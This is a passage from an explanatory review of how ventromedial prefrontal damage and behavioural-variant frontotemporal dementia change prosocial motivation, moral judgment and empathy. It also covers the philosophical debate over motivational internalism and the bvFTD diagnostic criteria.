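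Each participant first squeezed a grip sensor as hard as possible, so that the researchers could adjust the task to that person's strength. On every trial, the participant could rest for one credit or work for between two and ten. Working meant squeezing at 30% to 70% of maximum strength for at least one second out of three. In 75 trials the credits were for the participant, and in another 75 they were for an anonymous stranger, whose gloved hand the participant had seen waving round a door. The stranger was working with the researchers, but no participant reported doubting that their choices affected someone else.

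The vmPFC patients earned about 27% fewer credits for the stranger than healthy people did, and about 24% fewer than patients with other damage, but they earned roughly as much for themselves as both groups did. They were also less willing than the other groups to work for the stranger, but about as willing to work for themselves.

The researchers then modelled how quickly effort reduced the value of a reward. In the model that fitted best, the value of an offer is the reward minus K times the square of the effort, where K measures how much a person minds the effort. If K is 0.2, an offer of eight credits for a squeeze at effort level 5 is worth 8 − 0.2 × 25 = 3, more than the one credit for resting. If K is 0.4, the same offer is worth −2, and the person will probably rest. Each participant had one K for their own rewards and another for the stranger's. The K for the stranger's rewards was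 about twice as high in vmPFC patients as in patients with other damage, but the K for their own rewards was almost identical in the two groups. Every group minded effort more when someone else would benefit, so vmPFC damage increased a bias that people without it also have.

Some patients chose to help but then did not squeeze hard enough. On trials where they chose to work, the vmPFC group succeeded 95% of the time when working for themselves and 87% when working for the stranger, compared with 98% and 97% in healthy people. Lockwood and colleagues call this "superficial prosociality". This evidence is weaker than the evidence on choices, because the vmPFC group did not differ significantly in force from patients with damage elsewhere.

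The amount of effort required also influenced the patients less than it influenced healthy people, whoever received the reward. The patients accepted fewer of the easiest offers (81% against 92%) but about as many of the hardest (63% against 64%).

The effect also depended on where in the vmPFC the damage was. Damage near the midline was associated with less work for the stranger and more for oneself, while patients with damage further to the side worked relatively more for the stranger and were less willing to work for themselves. This comparison is only among vmPFC patients, so it does not show that the damage made anyone more generous. It also rests on few people, since the analysis could include points in the brain where only five patients had damage. But if the result holds, studies that treat the vmPFC as a single region may average together opposite effects.

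The experiment is direct evidence that vmPFC damage can reduce a person's motivation to help others while leaving their motivation to help themselves largely intact. The paper describes the effect of midline damage as "antisocial", which seems too strong for declining to squeeze a grip sensor on behalf of a stranger. The patients were not tested before their injuries, and the results cannot show how they treat their families.

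One study suggests that the loss does not extend to every kind of concern. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (September 2026), Scheffer, Reber and colleagues let people choose between describing the appearance of a child refugee in a photograph and focusing on the child's feelings. They expected vmPFC patients to avoid the feelings more than others did, but the 13 patients chose to focus on feelings in 47% of trials, compared with 44% for patients with other damage and 37% for healthy people. The three groups' results were also close in a similar task about imagining someone else's reaction.

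With such small groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The two experiments also measured different things, because squeezing a grip sensor for a stranger takes more effort than attending to a child's feelings. In earlier research that Scheffer and colleagues describe, participants overheard someone describe a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person. Most gave more to someone they thought was suffering, but vmPFC patients did not. A patient may therefore be willing to think about another person's feelings without those feelings changing what he does.

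### MJ and decisions that improve

Damage to the vmPFC can impair some decisions and spare others. MJ, a 59-year-old man, had injured the vmPFC on both sides 29 years earlier, when he was assaulted and fell on railings. He returned to his demanding job and kept it. But he hugged strangers, seemed to have less empathy, and had outbursts of temper that could last an hour, after which he wondered what the fuss was about. Like EVR, he struggled to choose in restaurants and could spend more than half an hour on a menu.

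In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) tested him, 16 patients with damage on one side of the inner frontal lobes, and 33 healthy people on a betting game. On each turn, the player chose one of two coloured squares and then decided how much to bet on it. Each square had a 30% or 70% chance of winning, and this changed about every 12 turns. The two squares changed independently, so both could be good or bad at once.

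MJ won £114, more than anyone else. The healthy players won £14 on average, and the patients with damage on one side won £8. MJ won more because he placed his large bets when his chosen square was likely to win, especially when he was repeating a choice that had just won. He did not pick the winning square significantly more often than the healthy players did.

Healthy players had two habits that made their bets less accurate. They tended to bet an amount close to their previous bet, even after switching squares. They also bet less when the square they had rejected was a good one, although its value did not affect their chance of winning. MJ's bets depended less than theirs on the previous bet and more on the value of the chosen square, but the rejected square still affected how much he bet. The patients with damage on one side showed both habits less strongly but won no more money.

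MJ was one patient playing one game, and he might have been a good gambler before his injury, but his result is evidence against the idea that vmPFC damage destroys the ability to value options or to adapt when they change. Only the latest chances of winning mattered in the game, so ignoring everything else was an advantage. Choices about what to order, whom to go into business with and whom to marry have no such single measure of success.

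### How well the location of damage predicts the change

These studies compare groups, and the location of damage predicts much less well what will happen to an individual. In the 2022 study by Barrash and colleagues, the extent of vmPFC damage and the patient's sex together explained 8.7% of the differences in the group of traits that includes insensitivity and irritability. Sex alone explained 4.1%, so the damage added less than 5%. For problems with planning and persistence, vmPFC damage explained only 2.1%. Barrash and colleagues describe these relationships as "decidedly modest".

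They also found that damage to the left vmPFC predicted social and emotional disturbance better than damage to the right. Published cases of acquired sociopathy suggest the opposite, at least in men. Of the 85 cases collected in *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (De Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019), 37 involved damage on one side, and in 26 of those it was on the right. But these patients were selected because their behaviour was antisocial, so the collection cannot show how often right-sided damage leaves behaviour unchanged. Barrash and colleagues suggest that right frontal damage improves the personality of a few patients, which could hide its harmful effects in a group average.

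Similar changes can follow damage outside the vmPFC, including to the front of the temporal lobes, the thalamus or the brainstem, and some people with extensive damage to both frontal lobes do not become antisocial. These changes are hard to tie to the vmPFC partly because the region has no agreed borders, and two patients in the same study may have damage to different parts of it.

Researchers use lesion network mapping to try to explain why damage in different places can cause the same symptom. They trace each patient's lesion onto a standard brain and use scans of healthy people to find regions whose activity is normally correlated with activity at the lesion's location. They then look for regions that show this correlation for many of the lesions. The idea is that damage anywhere in a network may cause the same symptom by disrupting the network.

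In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 61 published cases of aggression after brain damage. No single region was damaged in even half of them. The researchers used scans of 1,000 healthy people to sort the lesions into two clusters. Most of the 14 lesions in one cluster were connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, and most of the 47 in the other were connected to the vmPFC. The vmPFC cluster included 25 patients with reported criminal behaviour. The original reports did not describe aggressive behaviour in 11 of the 61 patients, whom the researchers included because their crimes were violent.

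A few weeks earlier, in January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues published a serious criticism of the method, *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. The scans of healthy people amount to one large table, in which each row lists how strongly a region is connected to every other region. Mapping a lesion means looking up its row, and mapping a group of patients means adding up their rows. If the lesions are scattered widely, the sum approaches the total of all the rows, which is the same whether the patients have migraine, addiction or aggression, and mainly shows which regions have strong connections in general.

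To test this, the researchers took lesions from a study of patients who had lost the sense of controlling their own actions and moved them to random places in the brain. They did this 1,000 times, and the resulting maps usually resembled the original closely, with a median correlation of .84. When they re-analysed 102 published networks, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal lobes recurred in up to 74% of the maps.

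As a precaution against this problem, Miller and colleagues had compared their cases with 716 lesions that caused other symptoms. The comparison should remove some of what all lesion maps have in common. But the comparison and the sorting into clusters both still rely on the same table of connections, so the clusters could partly reflect how healthy brains are organised. Their smaller cluster is especially doubtful, because its main regions include the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which van den Heuvel and colleagues found in maps of many unrelated disorders. The vmPFC cluster agrees better with the other evidence on social behaviour, but that evidence comes from patients with damage to the vmPFC itself and does not depend on network maps.

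## Whether moral knowledge survives when moral conduct fails

Suppose a man with vmPFC damage promises to collect his daughter from school but stays in a bar instead. He may no longer think that promises matter, he may think they matter but feel no motivation to keep this one, or he may feel motivated to keep it but stay anyway. His conduct is the same in each case, so it cannot show whether he has lost his values or still has them but no longer acts on them. Researchers have therefore asked patients what they think is right and compared the answers with how they live.

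### What EVR could still work out

In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*, Saver and Damasio (1991) tested EVR, the accountant whose life fell apart after his operation. He did at least as well as healthy people at suggesting ways to handle social situations, predicting the consequences of actions, planning the steps towards a social goal and reasoning about moral dilemmas.

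EVR evidently still knew how people ought to behave. But the tests only required him to talk about a problem, whereas in everyday life he first had to notice it.

Some patients may fail to notice how other people feel. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared how well people interpret nonverbal expressions of emotion. The 20 patients with vmPFC damage did worse than 23 healthy people, but nine patients with damage to the outer frontal lobes did not. A patient may therefore know that it is wrong to humiliate a guest but not see that the guest feels humiliated.

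### Sacrificing one person to save several

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides. They compared these patients with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose damage lay outside the regions most important for emotion. Interviews and relatives' reports indicated a severe loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt in five of the vmPFC patients and a milder loss in the sixth. Two of the six had low memory scores (59 and 74, against a population average of 100), so not all of them had intact memory.

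The moral scenarios were either "impersonal" or "personal", meaning that the person would have to harm someone directly. Ten other people rated the personal actions as much more emotional, at 5.9 out of 7 compared with 3.0. The researchers then divided the personal scenarios by how far the comparison groups agreed about them:

| Type of scenario | Number | Example | Answers of the vmPFC patients |
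|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | – | Similar to the other groups |
| Impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Similar to the other groups |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | Always no |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Smothering your baby to save a number of people | Yes more often than the other groups |

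In the high-conflict scenarios, the odds of a vmPFC patient saying yes were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If healthy people said yes half the time, patients would say yes about 82% of the time. With so few patients, the difference was only just statistically significant, but patients were more likely to say yes in all 13 scenarios.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew two rules, to save as many people as possible and not to harm anyone. When the rules conflict, horror at harming someone stops most people from choosing to do it. Without that horror, the patients were more likely to endorse harming someone to save more people. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, propose that the vmPFC normally helps produce the horror by checking the act against a principle such as not killing innocent people.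 They cite an experiment in which patients showed no emotional response before endorsing harm.

Evidence from the ultimatum game suggests that the patients had not become utilitarians, who believe that the right act is the one with the best overall result. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the total would accept any offer, but vmPFC patients refuse unfair offers more often than healthy people do. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger.

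The wording of the scenarios also makes the result hard to interpret. Each ended with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" A patient who says he would smother the baby may think it right, or may think it wrong but expect to do it anyway.

### Judging people who try to do harm and fail

In a later experiment, reported in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked participants directly about right and wrong. They varied a person's intention and the outcome independently. For example, a woman puts powder in a friend's coffee, believing it is either sugar or poison, and the powder is in fact either sugar or poison. Participants rated her action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

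The nine vmPFC patients rated failed attempts to harm as more permissible than healthy people or patients with other brain damage did. Their ratings of accidents, successful attempts and harmless acts were similar to those of the comparison groups. All nine rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents, while the comparison groups tended to rate accidents as more permissible.

The patients rated a failed poisoning as worse than a harmless act, so they understood the woman's intention. But when nobody got hurt, they gave her intention less weight than other people did. Young and colleagues think the intention did not provoke the usual emotional reaction in the patients, though they did not measure emotion during the task.

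Weak self-control cannot easily explain this result, because a person rating a stranger's conduct on a keyboard has no temptation to resist. The patients' moral evaluation itself therefore seems to have changed in this kind of case. The finding does not show how often such changes occur, and it is not fully independent of the earlier one, because five of the nine patients were also in the study of dilemmas.

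### Damage before a child has learned the rules

EVR and the patients in these experiments grew up with a working vmPFC. In 1999, Steven Anderson and other researchers at the University of Iowa described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Like patients injured as adults, the two had normal basic cognitive abilities but behaved badly towards other people and ignored the future consequences of their decisions. They also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, which patients injured as adults did not. The researchers suggested that the early damage had kept the two from learning complex social conventions and moral rules.

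*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy, B.W., whose left vmPFC had formed abnormally before birth. His intelligence was average. He lied and stole without remorse, and persuaded friends to steal money from their parents for him. After his father restrained him to protect another child, B.W. waited until the next day and hit his father on the head with a wrench. His parents were caring, and none of his five siblings had similar problems.

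B.W. took a moral reasoning test developed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which scores people's reasons for a decision rather than the decision itself. His reasons were mostly about avoiding trouble for himself, which is typical of the earliest stage of moral development. Another test measured whether a child can tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. He correctly judged moral wrongs to be worse, especially when they caused physical pain. He gave pain as the reason not to punch someone in the face, but possible detention as the reason not to break a swing.

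B.W. had therefore learned something about morality without a normal left vmPFC, although his right vmPFC looked normal on scans. The effects of his vmPFC damage are also hard to isolate, because he had epilepsy, and when surgeons later removed tissue from his brain, they found abnormal cells in the left amygdala, a temporal lobe structure important for fear and other emotions. Boes and colleagues note that two people with similar vmPFC damage acquired in adulthood had mild behavioural problems or none. Either the early timing of B.W.'s damage or the abnormality in his amygdala could explain why his problems were so much worse.

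*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* (Bahia, Takada and colleagues, 2013) describes a man who was injured at nine, when he pushed an iron bar into a moving sawmill pulley and the bar swung back and broke his skull. He had been well-mannered, but after the injury he became disobedient and quarrelsome. As an adult, he attacked friends over trivial matters and punched his teenage son in front of the boy's friends. Afterwards he had suicidal thoughts. He avoided apologising to the friends he had attacked because he feared that a rebuke would make him attack them again.

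His memory was largely intact. He could recite long passages of the Bible, and he remembered a story after a delay better than about 85% of people, though his visual memory was mildly impaired. Bahia and colleagues stress that he felt guilty and partly understood his own behaviour, and suggest that he had already learned most social rules by age nine. His brain was also less damaged on the left side, which may have helped. His outbursts look like a failure of control in someone who still cared about what he had done.

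### The argument against motivational internalism

Philosophers have used patients like EVR to test motivational internalism, the theory that moral judgments motivate by their nature. According to internalism, if you sincerely judge that you ought to keep a promise, you must have at least some motivation to keep it, though not necessarily enough to make you do so. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral judgment and motivation* explains that even a person who ends up lying can have some motivation to be honest. Externalists think moral judgments usually motivate people, but only because of something else about the person, such as a desire to be good or an intact emotional system.

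Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that vmPFC patients refute internalism:

1. People with vmPFC damage judge that some acts are right and others are wrong.
2. They have no motivation to act on these judgments.
3. If internalism is true, nobody can make a moral judgment without having some motivation to act on it.
4. Therefore, internalism is false.

An internalist could claim only that moral judgments motivate rational people. Anyone unmoved by their own moral judgments would then count as irrational, so no patient could be a counterexample. Roskies considers this weak form of internalism philosophically uninteresting. Her opponents have mostly kept the stronger version and questioned whether patients really make moral judgments or really lack motivation.

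### Whether the patients believe what they say

The philosopher Michael Cholbi accepts that vmPFC patients reason well about morality but doubts that they believe their conclusions. An atheist can similarly explain what a religion forbids without accepting any of it. Roskies answered Cholbi in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (Roskies, 2006). If someone accepts only that selling people is wrong if enslaving them is, he cannot say whether selling people is wrong unless he also has a view about slavery. Patients answer questions like this, and usually give the same answers as other people.

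Cholbi could say that patients with vmPFC damage merely suppose slavery is wrong. Roskies objects that the damage would then have to remove a person's moral beliefs and leave suppositions with the same content, and nothing known about the vmPFC suggests that damage to it does this. Cholbi also suspects that patients give conventional answers because they are in an experiment. But healthy participants are under the same pressure, and patients who behave inappropriately even in the laboratory do not seem eager to make a good impression.

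A harder objection is that speech is only one sign of belief. If a man says the ice is safe but refuses to step on it, we doubt that he believes what he says. Cholbi argues that someone who believes an act is right characteristically behaves accordingly. Roskies replies that if "characteristically" means "always", Cholbi is assuming that internalism is true, but if it means "usually", there can be exceptions, and vmPFC patients may be among them.

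Her reply does not remove all doubt, because a man who praises honesty but lies every day gives us some reason to question his sincerity. But vmPFC patients also fail to act on beliefs that have nothing to do with morality. In the gambling task, some patients kept choosing from decks they had called bad, and few people would conclude that they didn't really believe the decks were bad.

Cholbi's other argument is that vmPFC patients cannot reliably report their own moral beliefs, because they have difficulty understanding other people's minds. Roskies points out that they mainly have difficulty understanding emotions. Patients do poorly on tests of whether they recognise that a tactless remark has hurt someone, but they can tell when another person has a false belief. People also do not need to read their own facial expressions to know what they believe.

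Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defend internalism in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. One possibility they raise is that a patient who calls stealing wrong means only that society calls it wrong. Philosophers call this using a moral word in an "inverted commas" sense.

Roskies thinks people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. On her account, adult patients learned their moral beliefs normally, and the damage later cut the connection through which those beliefs produce emotion and action. She compares them with people who have hippocampal damage, who struggle to form new memories but keep older ones. Nobody doubts that these people believe what they remember from before the injury.

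The comparison explains how moral knowledge could survive, but it also implies that adults with vmPFC damage should struggle to learn new moral rules. None of the experiments described here tested that prediction. B.W. could recognise moral wrongs, which suggests that the region may not be necessary for acquiring every moral concept, at least when only one side is damaged.

Internalists have a stronger objection. Their theory is about a person's judgments of what he himself ought to do, while the experiments used invented situations. Yang argues in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient* that such experiments cannot guarantee that a patient has sincerely made a judgment of this kind. The man in the bar may agree that fathers should keep their promises but never think "I ought to leave now", and EVR's good scores cannot rule this out.

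The experiments by Koenigs and Young, both published after Roskies's reply to Cholbi, also complicate her claim that the patients' moral beliefs are normal. The patients' answers differed from other people's in the high-conflict dilemmas and the failed poisonings. An internalist can say that the feeling and the judgment disappeared together in these cases, as the theory would predict. But the patients still condemned successful poisonings and rejected abandoning a baby for convenience, despite their reduced empathy and guilt. Their general moral beliefs therefore seem to have survived, even though their judgments about some particular cases changed.

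Kumar's *Psychopathy and internalism* (2020) suggests a way to describe such mixed results. Both sides in the debate about psychopaths tend to define moral judgment in ways that favour their own theory. Kumar looks for a definition that depends on neither theory, and concludes that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent. It may also be impaired in people with vmPFC damage, though probably less so.

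### Whether the patients lack motivation

Roskies's argument against internalism works only if the patients have no motivation at all, because internalism allows motivation to be weak or outweighed by a stronger desire. Kennett and Fine suggest that the patients are motivated. In a later reply, *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, they maintain that the evidence Roskies cites does not undermine internalism.

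Part of the evidence that patients lack motivation is that their skin conductance hardly rises when they see disturbing pictures. Yang argues that this is probably a poor measure of motivation. A nurse who has stopped sweating at the sight of blood may still work hard to help an injured patient.

Roskies can reply that the vmPFC sends signals to the brain's emotional and motivational systems, so damage to it should weaken both. This makes reduced motivation plausible but does not establish that none is left. In the effort experiment by Lockwood and colleagues, vmPFC patients worked less for a stranger than healthy people did, but they still worked a good deal. The researchers did not ask whether participants thought they ought to help, so the result does not directly test internalism, but it does make a complete absence of moral motivation less likely.

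Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, offers an explanation that fits this evidence. Patients may make weaker judgments about what they ought to do, which produce weaker motivation, and their existing desires outweigh it. On this account, the man in the bar feels some pull to leave, but less than he would have felt before his injury, and his desire for another drink is as strong as ever.

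Strong internalism has therefore not been disproved, since nobody has shown that a patient sincerely judged that he ought to do something but had no motivation at all to do it. But whether patients have kept their values does not depend on that debate. Even if internalism is true, vmPFC damage can greatly weaken a person's motivation to do what is right while leaving most of their stated moral beliefs unchanged.

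### How to tell changed values from failed control

*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) describes a view on which a moral act requires a person to recognise that a situation raises a moral question, judge what is right, choose it over the alternatives, and persist until it is done. A patient could fail at any of these steps. Researchers would have to measure several of them in the same person to find out which, but most studies of vmPFC patients have measured one or two.

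A first step could be to ask the patient about his own situation while he is in it. If the man in the bar says that he should leave and means it, but stays, his judgment has survived and he fails to act on it. Regret the next day about losing his daughter's trust would suggest that he still values his promise, though regret about the row that followed would not. An effort to prevent a repeat, such as asking a friend to make him leave on time, would be stronger evidence.

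Changing the circumstances would also help distinguish poor control from indifference to promises. If poor control is the problem, an alarm on his phone or a bar that serves no alcohol should make him more reliable, even when nobody would find out if he broke his word. If he no longer cares about promises, reminders should make little difference unless he expects someone to check on him.

Lockwood's effort task already removes much of the temptation, since participants did not have to hold back anger or resist a drink. The patients were also about as willing as other people to work for themselves. Poor impulse control therefore cannot easily explain why they did less for a stranger. Lower concern for the stranger's welfare is a better explanation. That would be a change in what the patients value, even if they would still say that helping people is good.

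None of these studies measured the patients' values before the damage, and the Iowa Scales cannot supply that measurement. Researchers could give patients awaiting surgery for tumours like EVR's the same moral questions and the same effort task before the operation and again several months later, and compare them with people who have had operations elsewhere in the brain. A tumour may already have affected the patient by the first test, but the comparison would not depend on anyone's memory of what the patient used to believe.

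## How behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia erodes empathy and restraint

Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) causes many of the same changes as vmPFC damage, including tactlessness, poor judgment and indifference to other people, but they develop gradually and get worse as the disease spreads.

### The course of the disease

The first symptoms usually appear in the fifties. Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*, reviewed the records of 176 patients whose disease had been confirmed at autopsy. On average, patients developed symptoms at 58, first saw a specialist about three years later, and died just under eight years after the first symptoms.

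Apathy is the most common first sign. A patient may give up a hobby or lose interest in his job, and later need someone to prompt him to start and finish brushing his teeth. His family may notice that he no longer hugs them or seeks out their company. Other patients first become disinhibited and may touch strangers, make crude jokes or start gambling. Most eventually show both kinds of change. Early on, a patient may have little difficulty with formal cognitive tests but be unable to keep a job or live alone.

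*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review by Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), summarises the published case of Mr. U, a 58-year-old man with early bvFTD. He had less empathy than normal and trouble recognising emotions, and scans showed shrinkage in his frontal lobes, temporal lobes and insula. Yet he reasoned about moral problems impartially and altruistically. His generous principles had survived, or perhaps grown stronger, while his emotional responses to people weakened.

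The disease later affects other abilities. About 15% of the patients in the autopsy study developed signs of motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses the muscles, and about 12% developed other movement problems. In the advanced stages, patients are usually too disabled to do anything that takes planning, though they may still have outbursts.

Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Fourteen years later*, found a longer median survival, 10.4 years from first symptoms, in 110 patients at a specialist clinic in Sydney. They excluded people who also had motor neurone disease, which shortens life, and this may explain part of the difference.

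### The 2011 diagnostic criteria

No blood test or scan can yet identify bvFTD by itself, so doctors rely on a list of features that Rascovsky and 45 other specialists agreed on. To meet the criteria, a patient must be getting worse and have at least three of the six features below. Each feature must be persistent or recurrent, and the first four should appear early, which usually means within three years of the first symptoms. The last column shows the proportion of the Sydney patients who had each feature at their first visit.

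| Feature | Examples | Sydney patients |
|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition | Kissing strangers, offensive jokes, reckless driving, giving out credit card details | 81% |
| Apathy or inertia | Dropping hobbies, needing prompts to begin or continue routine tasks | 89% |
| Loss of sympathy or empathy | Hurtful remarks, disregard for someone's pain, emotional coldness | 83% |
| Repetitive or compulsive behaviour | Tapping, hoarding, walking fixed routes, retelling the same story | 53% |
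| Changes in eating | Craving sweets, bingeing, putting inedible objects in the mouth | 81% |
| A particular pattern of test results | Poor executive function, with memory and spatial skills relatively spared | 14.5% |

A patient with three features has "possible" bvFTD. A "probable" diagnosis also requires a clear decline in everyday functioning and a scan showing shrinkage or reduced activity in the frontal or anterior temporal lobes. These requirements help exclude people with the "phenocopy syndrome", a condition of unknown cause in which people behave in the same way but do not get worse and have normal scans. A "definite" diagnosis requires a disease-causing mutation or an examination of brain tissue.

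A patient can meet the empathy criterion by losing either cognitive or affective empathy, so two patients with the same diagnosis may differ in which kind they have lost.

When Rascovsky and colleagues applied the new criteria to the 137 autopsied patients with enough information, 86% met the standard for possible bvFTD and 76% for probable bvFTD. Only 53% met the older criteria from 1998, which required all five core features. Every patient in the study had the disease, so it could not measure how often the new criteria would wrongly diagnose people without it. The doctors who reviewed the records also knew the diagnosis, which may have made them more likely to see its features.

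Urso, Giannoni‐Luza and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, pooled later studies that did include people with other conditions. If doctors assessed 100 people with bvFTD and 100 with something else, the pooled figures suggest that the probable criteria would correctly identify 90 of the first group and wrongly include 15 of the second. The possible criteria would correctly identify 94 but wrongly include 40. Only three or four studies support each pair of figures, and the estimate of 40 is especially uncertain.

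The Sydney study shows which features contribute most to the diagnosis, but not how accurate the criteria are, because everyone in it had already met them. Most of the behavioural features were very common, but only 16 of the 110 patients had the required pattern of test results, which is poor executive function with memory and spatial skills spared. Poor executive function was common (73%), but often came with memory or spatial problems. Piguet and colleagues propose dropping the requirement that memory and spatial skills be spared, and adding a criterion for problems with social cognition.

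In the 2011 study, by contrast, 68% of patients with clear information had the required pattern. Much of this gap may come from how the two studies defined the pattern. The 2011 reviewers judged from clinical notes whether memory was better preserved than executive function, while the Sydney team applied fixed cut-offs to test scores.

Even patients with a probable diagnosis may not have frontotemporal disease. Of the 27 Sydney patients whose brains were examined after death, eight had Alzheimer's disease instead. Studies of living patients diagnosed with bvFTD, including the experiments described below, probably include some people with Alzheimer's.

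### How distress could be noticed but have no force

Early on, bvFTD tends to damage the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. These regions form the core of the salience network, which helps a person pick out what matters at a given moment and respond to it. The disease also affects the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC and helps a person weigh the likely consequences of an action.

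Suppose a man is watching television when his wife begins to cry. His heart beats a little faster. The anterior insula registers this change, which makes her crying feel urgent, and the anterior cingulate cortex helps him turn his attention from the screen and start moving. The orbitofrontal cortex helps him judge that comforting her is worth missing the end of the programme.

If the salience network is failing, the same man may still see that his wife is crying and be able to explain why. But his body reacts weakly, or he barely notices the reaction, so her crying holds his attention no more than the television does. In the somatic marker account of vmPFC damage, the patient loses only the emotional warning before a risky choice, whereas in bvFTD the reaction to the event itself may be missing.

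The anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex contain large, spindle-shaped cells called von Economo neurons, which are rare elsewhere in the brain. In 2006 the neurologist William Seeley and his colleagues reported that people with frontotemporal dementia had lost many of these cells from the anterior cingulate cortex, while people with Alzheimer's disease had largely kept theirs. The cells may carry signals about the body's state quickly to distant regions, in which case their loss would weaken the network early. But researchers do not know exactly what these neurons do, and other cells die too, so their loss may mark where the disease begins without being the main reason empathy fails.

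Different symptoms also seem to depend partly on different brain regions. *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (Chatzidimitriou, Sioka and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier scanning studies that linked apathy to low blood flow in several areas, most consistently the anterior cingulate cortex. These studies linked impulsive or inappropriate behaviour to the orbitofrontal cortex.

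Their own results fit this picture only loosely. They scanned 25 people within three years of the first symptoms and asked relatives to rate each patient's personality now and about 20 years before the illness. Patients who had become much less outgoing tended to have lower blood flow in part of the right anterior cingulate cortex, but also in two regions outside the salience network. Patients with more behavioural problems overall tended to have lower blood flow in the upper and outer parts of the right frontal lobe. Some of these links may be due to chance, because the study compared so many regions and traits in only 25 people.

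### Watching someone else's pain

If the salience network account is right, seeing another person in pain should produce an unusually weak response in the regions involved in feeling. Lindberg, Li and colleagues tested this in 28 people with bvFTD and 28 healthy people of similar age (*Altered Empathy Processing in Frontotemporal Dementia*, 2024). Each participant, in a scanner, read the question "What is the hand feeling?" and then saw a photograph of a hand. A needle was pricking the hand in 20 photographs, and a cotton bud was touching it in another 20. The researchers subtracted the brain's response to the cotton bud from its response to the needle to isolate the response specific to pain.

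Healthy people responded more strongly to the needle than to the cotton bud in 12 areas of the brain, but patients did so in only two. In the regions that earlier studies had tied to affective empathy, the average response was 20.9% in healthy people and −1.3% in patients, so the patients' brains responded to both about equally. The two groups did not differ significantly in the regions tied to cognitive empathy.

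One would expect this if patients understood that the needle hurt but were not moved by it. However, the published results omit the participants' answers to the question, so it is unclear whether every patient recognised the pain. The groups may also have been too small to reveal a moderate difference in the cognitive regions.

Patients with a stronger brain response tended to get higher ratings for empathic concern from people who knew them well (a correlation of .50, with a plausible range of .06 to .78). These informants gave the patients an average rating of 3.14 for concern, about the same as the 3.11 that healthy people gave themselves. People may judge themselves more strictly than they judge a relative, but the similar ratings leave some doubt about how much concern these patients had lost.

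Another study, which Capitani and colleagues reviewed, supports the idea that concern can fail separately from other abilities. It compared 37 people with bvFTD with 30 healthy people and found that the patients did worse on several aspects of empathy. Their difficulty understanding other people's states of mind seemed to depend on poor executive function and trouble recognising emotions, but neither problem explained their reduced concern.

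### Trading shocks for money

In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested patients' willingness to hurt others more directly than by measuring brain responses to photographs. They asked 23 people with bvFTD and 20 with Alzheimer's disease to make 82 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The participant always received the money, but the shocks were for either the participant or another person. For ethical reasons the shocks were imaginary, and the researchers did not present them as real.

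They used the choices to calculate each person's harm aversion, called κ (kappa), with this formula:

value of the more harmful option = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

A person with a κ of 0 considers only the money, and a person with a κ of 1 considers only the shocks. Suppose one option brings eight more units of money and ten more shocks than the other. If κ is 0.6, its value is 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 10 = −2.8, so the person will probably refuse it. If κ is 0.3, its value is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.6, so the person will probably accept it.

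After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and general cognitive ability, κ for harming another person was 0.33 lower in the bvFTD group than in the Alzheimer's group. But κ for harming oneself was also lower, by 0.32. The patients may therefore have been less sensitive to bad outcomes for anyone, including themselves. They may also have wanted the money more, since κ measures only how a person trades money against harm. In the effort experiment by Lockwood and colleagues, the change in vmPFC patients was more selective and mainly affected their work for a stranger.

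Participants with a lower κ for harming others tended to get worse ratings from informants for empathic concern, perspective taking and callousness. They also broke more rules in non-aggressive ways, but showed no sign of being more aggressive. Aggression in dementia may therefore have a different cause, such as irritability or strong negative emotion. Scores for attention and executive function did not predict κ.

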